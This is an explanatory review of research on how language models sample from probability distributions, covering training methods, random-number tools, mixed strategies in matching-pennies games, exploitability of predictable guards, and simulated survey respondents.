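The harder test used 100 targets from five kinds of distribution absent from training. The table compares the method with two alternatives. One chooses a separate temperature for each target, and the other is supervised training, which uses log loss to match all the prescribed probabilities directly. MMLU is the broad multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

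| Method | Median excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Of the methods that caused no measurable loss of general ability, the witness advantage produced the lowest error, but it removed only 36% of the original error. The remaining excess TV of 0.376 is still large, since it means more than a third of the probability is on the wrong outcomes. Even on the training targets, the trained model spread its answers too widely for some kinds of distribution. Supervised training did better on new parameters, with an excess TV of 0.094, but it damaged the model's other abilities.

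In the biased-coin example from the earlier comparison, the prompt set the probability of heads at 0.5%. Training lowered the model's internal probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%. The model now answers tails in most conversations, but heads is still about eight times too likely.

Results were better on prompts with at most six options. Arabi and colleagues trained the same model on the answers people in different countries gave to opinion questions and on coloured balls in an urn. On new prompts of both kinds, the excess TV was 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the best of four temperatures. When the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the respondent's country or the balls in the urn, training removed 56% to 69% of the excess TV. This training also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

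### Training on example draws

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, used supervised training on a wider range of models, teaching 12 assistants with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to draw numbers from 24 kinds of probability distribution. The training changed only a small set of added parameters. They switched off reasoning, so the models learned to give the number immediately.

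They compared two ways to present the target. The "soft" version calculates the right probability for each possible next token. Suppose the valid answers are 10, 12 and 7, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and each digit is a token. The first token should be 1 half the time and 7 half the time. After a 1, the next token should be 0 with probability 40% and 2 with probability 60%.

The "hard" version trains the model on individual draws, such as 7, 12, 7 and 10, with the usual log loss on each. The model can then learn the odds the way a base model does from text. This takes more training because each draw gives little information about the odds. Baldelli and colleagues used 1,988 training steps for the hard version and 189 for the soft one, but the two performed about equally well when trained for the same number of steps.

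Both versions reduced the error for nearly every model on 12 kinds of distribution absent from training, typically to between a quarter and a half of its original size. The error is the Wasserstein distance divided by the width of the target distribution. The 12 kinds included choices between two outcomes and among six, but the summary figures combine these with bell-shaped and other continuous distributions, so they don't show how accurate the models became on a 70/30 choice. Across four rewordings of the prompt, each trained model's worst result was better than the original model's best.

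The training also affected requests with no stated odds, such as "tell me a random city". The number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the model's probability rose by a factor of about 10 to 100. This measures variety, since there are no correct odds for a random city. Baldelli and colleagues argue that training is most useful for such requests, because nobody can list all the valid answers in advance and pass them to a random number generator.

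Some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic, but predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Arabi and colleagues found much larger declines from supervised training of their small model. The two studies used different models, prompts and tests, so they don't show which part of the training causes the damage.

### How the methods compare

The studies measured accuracy on different tasks and models, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

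| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Independent across conversations? | Who needs the odds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number tool | Matches a perfect sampler on two options | One tool call | Yes, unless the seed repeats | The model, when it answers |
| Accepting or rejecting proposals | Mean error of 6 points for Llama 3.1, compared with 3 for a perfect sampler | One to two calls on average | Yes | The operator, who writes them into the prompt |
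| One string | Errors of roughly 5 to 15 points on two unequal options | A longer reply | Yes, but strings may be too similar | The model, when it answers |
| Two strings | Near-perfect on four equal options for one model | A still longer reply | Yes, but strings may be too similar | The model, when it answers |
| Training | Excess TV of 0.03 to 0.04 on familiar tasks with few options, 0.38 on unfamiliar distributions | Training once, then a normal reply | Yes | The trainer; the model can sometimes infer them later |

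Using a tool is best when one is available and the odds are known. Accepting or rejecting proposals also requires a program that flips a coin, and that program could make the choice more accurately by itself. The method is therefore more useful for studying how models handle probabilities than for everyday use. String methods suit a chatbot without tools, as long as the model is good at arithmetic and an error of a few percentage points doesn't matter.

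Training requires access to the model's parameters, which users of most commercial models don't have. The result also depends on the sampler settings. Both studies trained and tested at a temperature of 1, and a lower temperature would make a correctly trained model choose the likelier answer too often. A random-number tool is much less sensitive to temperature, because the randomness comes from the supplied number and the model only has to compare that number with 0.7.

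## When should a model choose at random, and what does failure cost?

A random-number tool or extra training is worthwhile only if the task calls for a random choice, as in a game against an opponent who can study the model's habits or a simulation of people who disagree with one another. A question with one right answer does not call for a random choice.

### Accuracy on a question with one right answer

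If a calibrated model has a confidence of p in the likelier of two answers, maximising is right with probability p and matching with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The difference is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never negative when p is at least 50%. The random draw is unrelated to the fact in question, so it replaces right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse.

| Confidence in the likelier answer | Accuracy when maximising | Accuracy when matching |
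|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

With two possible answers, matching lowers accuracy by at most 12.5 percentage points compared with maximising. The loss can be larger when there are more answers. If one answer has a probability of 50% and fifty others have 1% each, maximising is right 50% of the time and matching is right 25.5% of the time, a loss of 24.5 points.

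A user who asks once therefore gains more from "Boston, 70% sure" than from a random draw. The draw would give Rome to 30 users in 100 without telling them that the model had given Boston the higher probability. The stated confidence also helps users decide whether to check the answer. Suppose looking at a map takes $2 worth of time and a wrong answer costs $10. At 70% confidence, relying on the answer costs $3 on average, so the map is worth checking. At 90%, the average cost falls to $1, and it no longer is.

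Stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, and Wang and colleagues found that the frequency of an answer across samples was usually a better guide. An operator can collect 21 replies, return the most common answer and report its share as the confidence. If the model answers Boston 70% of the time, Boston will be the majority answer in 97% of such batches. Over many questions of this kind, the returned answer is right about 69% of the time, almost as often as with maximising. The share has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and it is uninformative if post-training has made the model repeat one answer whether or not it is right.

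Variation also helps when a program can check the answers. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the other has a 30% chance, two draws at those odds include the right answer 79% of the time, while two copies of the likelier answer include it 70% of the time. Sampling is more useful when nobody can list all the possibilities, as is often the case, because with only two the program could check both. Gu and colleagues mention evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes changes to existing solutions and the search keeps the best ones. The proposals have to vary, but they don't have to follow particular odds.

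### Games in which a predictable player loses

A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among actions with set probabilities. Foster's matching game, asymmetric matching pennies, comes from a 2001 study by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt and tests whether models can play one. Row picks Top or Bottom and wants to match Column's Left or Right, while Column wants a mismatch. The number k scales Row's prize for Top and Left. With a base prize of $10 and k = 8, the prizes are:

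| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can earn more by changing strategy alone. In this game, each player's probabilities must make the opponent's two actions equally profitable. If Row plays Top with probability r, Column earns 10r + 20(1 − r) from Left and 20r + 10(1 − r) from Right, which are equal at r = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns 80q + 10(1 − q) from Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal at q = 1/8, or 1/k in general. Raising Row's prize should therefore change how Column plays but leave Row's play at 50/50.

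People don't play this way. In Goeree and Holt's version of the k = 8 game, 96% of human subjects in Row's position chose Top. The six models in Foster's study, which reasoned before each answer, chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. If Column is equally likely to make either choice, Row expects $45 from Top and $15 from Bottom. Five of the six Qwen3.8 replies that Foster read for this role made that assumption about Column. The resemblance to people is harder to interpret for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which sometimes recognised the experiment. Goeree's or Holt's name appeared in its reasoning summaries for 42% of its Row replies when k was 4 and the base prize was $100.

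The models often worked out the equilibrium and then did not follow it. Foster read 68 replies from games with k = 4 or 8. All 48 from Gemma 4 (16), Qwen3.8 (12) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (20) calculated equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action, though three Haiku replies got their own probability wrong or left it unfinished. Some Column replies chose Right because it has the larger equilibrium probability, which turns a 7-in-8 chance into a certainty. Others noted that both actions earn the same in equilibrium and chose Left because it allows the largest joint prize.

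Haiku and Gemma 4 came close to the equilibrium as Column, probably because their choice among these competing arguments varied between reasoning traces. At k = 8, they played Left in 16.7% and 14.7% of replies, respectively, compared with the correct 12.5%.

### When models decline a random-number tool

All six models used a random-number tool almost every time when the prompt prescribed the odds, but in the game they had to decide whether randomising was worthwhile. The table shows their choices at k = 8, averaged over base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000.

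| Model | Top as Row, no tool | Top as Row, tool offered | Left as Column, no tool | Left as Column, tool offered | Decisions using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% | 85% |
| Nemotron | 96.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 73.7% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 56% |
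| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 14.7% | 9.0% | 2% |

At k = 2, where neither action has an advantage, every model used the tool in at least 96% of decisions. Gemma 4 and Gemini mostly stopped using it at k = 8, when the larger prize gave them a reason to favour one action. Nemotron kept using it but still played Left more than twice as often as it should have, so it must often have applied the wrong odds. A tool therefore fixes only one of the two possible failures, because the model still has to decide to randomise and find the right probabilities.

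Larger stakes made little difference. Multiplying the base prize by ten changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points, although the prizes were hypothetical.

### How much an opponent could gain

To estimate how much an opponent could gain from predictable play, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves. He used one half to find the opponent's best action and the other to calculate what that action would earn. Without this split, the estimate would include gains from exploiting patterns that arose by chance. The table gives the gain as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium earnings, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

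| Model | No tool | Tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5% (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1% (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron | 56.2% (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) |

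The cost depends on which action the opponent can predict. A Column player who knows that Row will play Top earns $20 instead of the equilibrium $15, but a Row player who knows that Column will play Left earns $80 instead of $18.75. Nemotron's figure is high because, without the tool, it chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its Column replies, so an opponent who knew the listing order could win the $80 in most games where Left came first.

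These gains are calculated, since no opponent played against the models, and Foster designed the analysis after reading the replies. The results for Haiku and GPT-6 Luna with the tool are compatible with no gain. But they don't show that the two models are unexploitable, because the upper bounds on the gain for an opponent who knew their exact probabilities are 14% and 19%.

One defence of the models is that the prompt described a one-time game and did not ask them to randomise. Against a stranger who plays the equilibrium, both actions have the same average payoff, so a model loses nothing by choosing one without a random draw. Not randomising is risky when the opponent has played the same model elsewhere. At k = 8, two Haiku replies to the same Row prompt agreed 90% of the time without the tool and 52% with it. Without the tool, an opponent could therefore use what they learned against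 one user's copy to help beat another's.

Foster recommends giving the model both the odds and the tool when the right odds are known. If the model has to choose its own strategy, its operator can measure before deployment how often it picks each action.

### An attacker who knows where the guard will look

In the server task by Gu and colleagues, the prompt already told the model to inspect four servers with equal probability. An attacker who knows the inspection frequencies targets the server with the lowest one, so

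attacker's success rate = 1 − lowest inspection frequency

A guard who chooses evenly among the four options limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. No other policy does better, because the least likely of four options can't have a probability above 25%. Based on 1,024 choices per model, the attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

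Sampling error explains very little of this difference. Even a perfect sampler would inspect one server least often by chance, but with 1,024 draws that would raise the calculated success rate only to about 76.6%.

The harm from predictable inspections depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who picks a server at random succeeds 75% of the time against any policy, including one that always inspects server C. A predictable guard therefore performs as well as a random one until an attacker learns its habits. The calculation treats all four servers as equally valuable. If one held more important data, the guard would need to inspect it more often, and someone would have to work out the right odds.

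### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers who use a model in place of survey respondents usually give it a persona, a short description of an imaginary person. Jang and colleagues specified each persona's race, sex, age, education, income and political party. Many real people fit such a description, and they don't all hold the same opinion.

Maximising can therefore distort the results even if the model knows the likeliest answer for every persona. Suppose 60% of people who fit one persona agree with a statement, and 55% of people who fit another do. If the two groups are the same size, 57.5% of people agree overall. A model that always gives each persona's likeliest answer would produce 100% agreement.

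Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with five possible answers, and collected one reply from each of 100 personas. To see how much the answers varied, they paired 20 of the questions with five personas and repeated each of the 100 pairs 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 pairs. One answer made up more than 90% of the replies for 80 pairs, including those 57.

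The pooled persona answers were less accurate than those from a single description of the population, with a mean total variation distance of 0.46 compared with 0.22. A poor choice of personas doesn't explain the gap, because the error was 0.48 when the researchers built personas from people who had answered each question.

A single description is enough for a researcher who only needs population percentages. Some simulations need a separate answer from each person, for example because later events depend on it. For these, Jang and colleagues propose rewording the prompt at random for each persona, which doesn't change the number of calls. A program picks from four orders for the answer options, three phrasings of the question and three ways to present the persona, giving 36 combinations.

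This reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36, or by 21%. The method also helped three smaller models:

| Model | Fixed prompt for each persona | Reworded prompts | One description of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

In a test on 13 questions, changing only the order of the options gave 60% of the improvement, and changing only the phrasing gave 56%. Changing both gave 99%, so how the prompt presented the persona hardly mattered.

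The randomness in this method comes from the program that picks the wording. The model may still give a fixed answer to each version, just as Gemma 4 appeared to mix in the matching game because its prompts used both listing orders. The original answers are so concentrated that almost any extra spread would reduce the error, so Jang and colleagues checked whether the added variation resembled real differences between people. The gaps between Democratic- and Republican-leaning personas correlated with the real gaps at 0.57 under the fixed prompt and 0.68 with reworded prompts. The method therefore adds some realistic variation, though nobody knows why changing the order of the options has this effect.

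### Predicting a person and reproducing a population

More recent models also vary too little. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks such as predicting people's moves in economic games and their answers to personality questions. For six leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the predictions was 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. It reached 93% for Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

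A small spread in a model's answers can be correct when the aim is to predict individuals. Suppose the information about each person explains 25% of the variance in human answers. If a model perfectly predicted the average answer given that information, its predictions would have only half the standard deviation of human answers, because the information can't predict the remaining variation. Adding random variation would make the simulated population more realistic but the individual predictions less accurate.

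The rankings in *BehaviorBench* partly reflect this conflict. Centaur-70B ranked second at reproducing populations and 18th at predicting individuals, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranked ninth for populations and third for individuals. But a model can do well at both, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for populations and second for individuals. Huang and colleagues also trained two models on behavioural data, which improved them by 46% to 63% at reproducing populations and by 4% to 12% at predicting individuals.

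### Internal probabilities as research data

Researchers can sometimes measure a model's odds without sampling random answers. Sun and Zhang argue for recording the model's internal probabilities at the point where it states its choice. If a price cut raises the probability of choosing Pampers from 49% to 51%, the model switches brands under greedy decoding, which looks like a strong reaction to the price. If the cut raises the probability from 1% to 49%, the choice stays the same and the much larger change goes unnoticed.

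Random sampling would reveal both changes eventually, but it takes many runs. Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to choose between Pampers, Huggies and neither at 16 different Pampers prices, with 1,000 runs at each price. They then measured how many runs per price a researcher would need to estimate the effect of price with 95% confidence:

| Required accuracy | Using internal probabilities | Counting choices |
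|---|---|---|
| Within 10% | 5 runs | 93 runs |
| Within 5% | 16 runs | 383 runs |

Internal probabilities are especially useful for rare answers. If an answer has a probability of 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the answer is one token long and the service reports its probability, the researcher could read that probability from a single run.

Sun and Zhang compared their estimates with GPT-4o's own choices over many runs but did not test whether real shoppers would choose the same way. Averaging internal probabilities also cannot correct a model whose probabilities are wrong. It would do little for the simulated surveys, because a persona that gives the same answer 50 times probably has an internal probability close to 100% for that answer. Averaging is also harder to apply to models that reason at length, because many services don't reveal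 the full reasoning trace.

### The purpose of the answer decides

Whether a model should choose at random depends on what its answer is for, even when the options are the same. Suppose an intruder is already in one of four servers, and the evidence gives server C a 40% chance and each of the others 20%. A guard with time for one inspection should choose C, which finds the intruder 40% of the time. Picking a server at random with those same probabilities would find the intruder only 28% of the time. But if the attacker has not yet struck and can study the guard's habits, and the servers are equally valuable, the guard should pick one at random, with a 25% chance for each.
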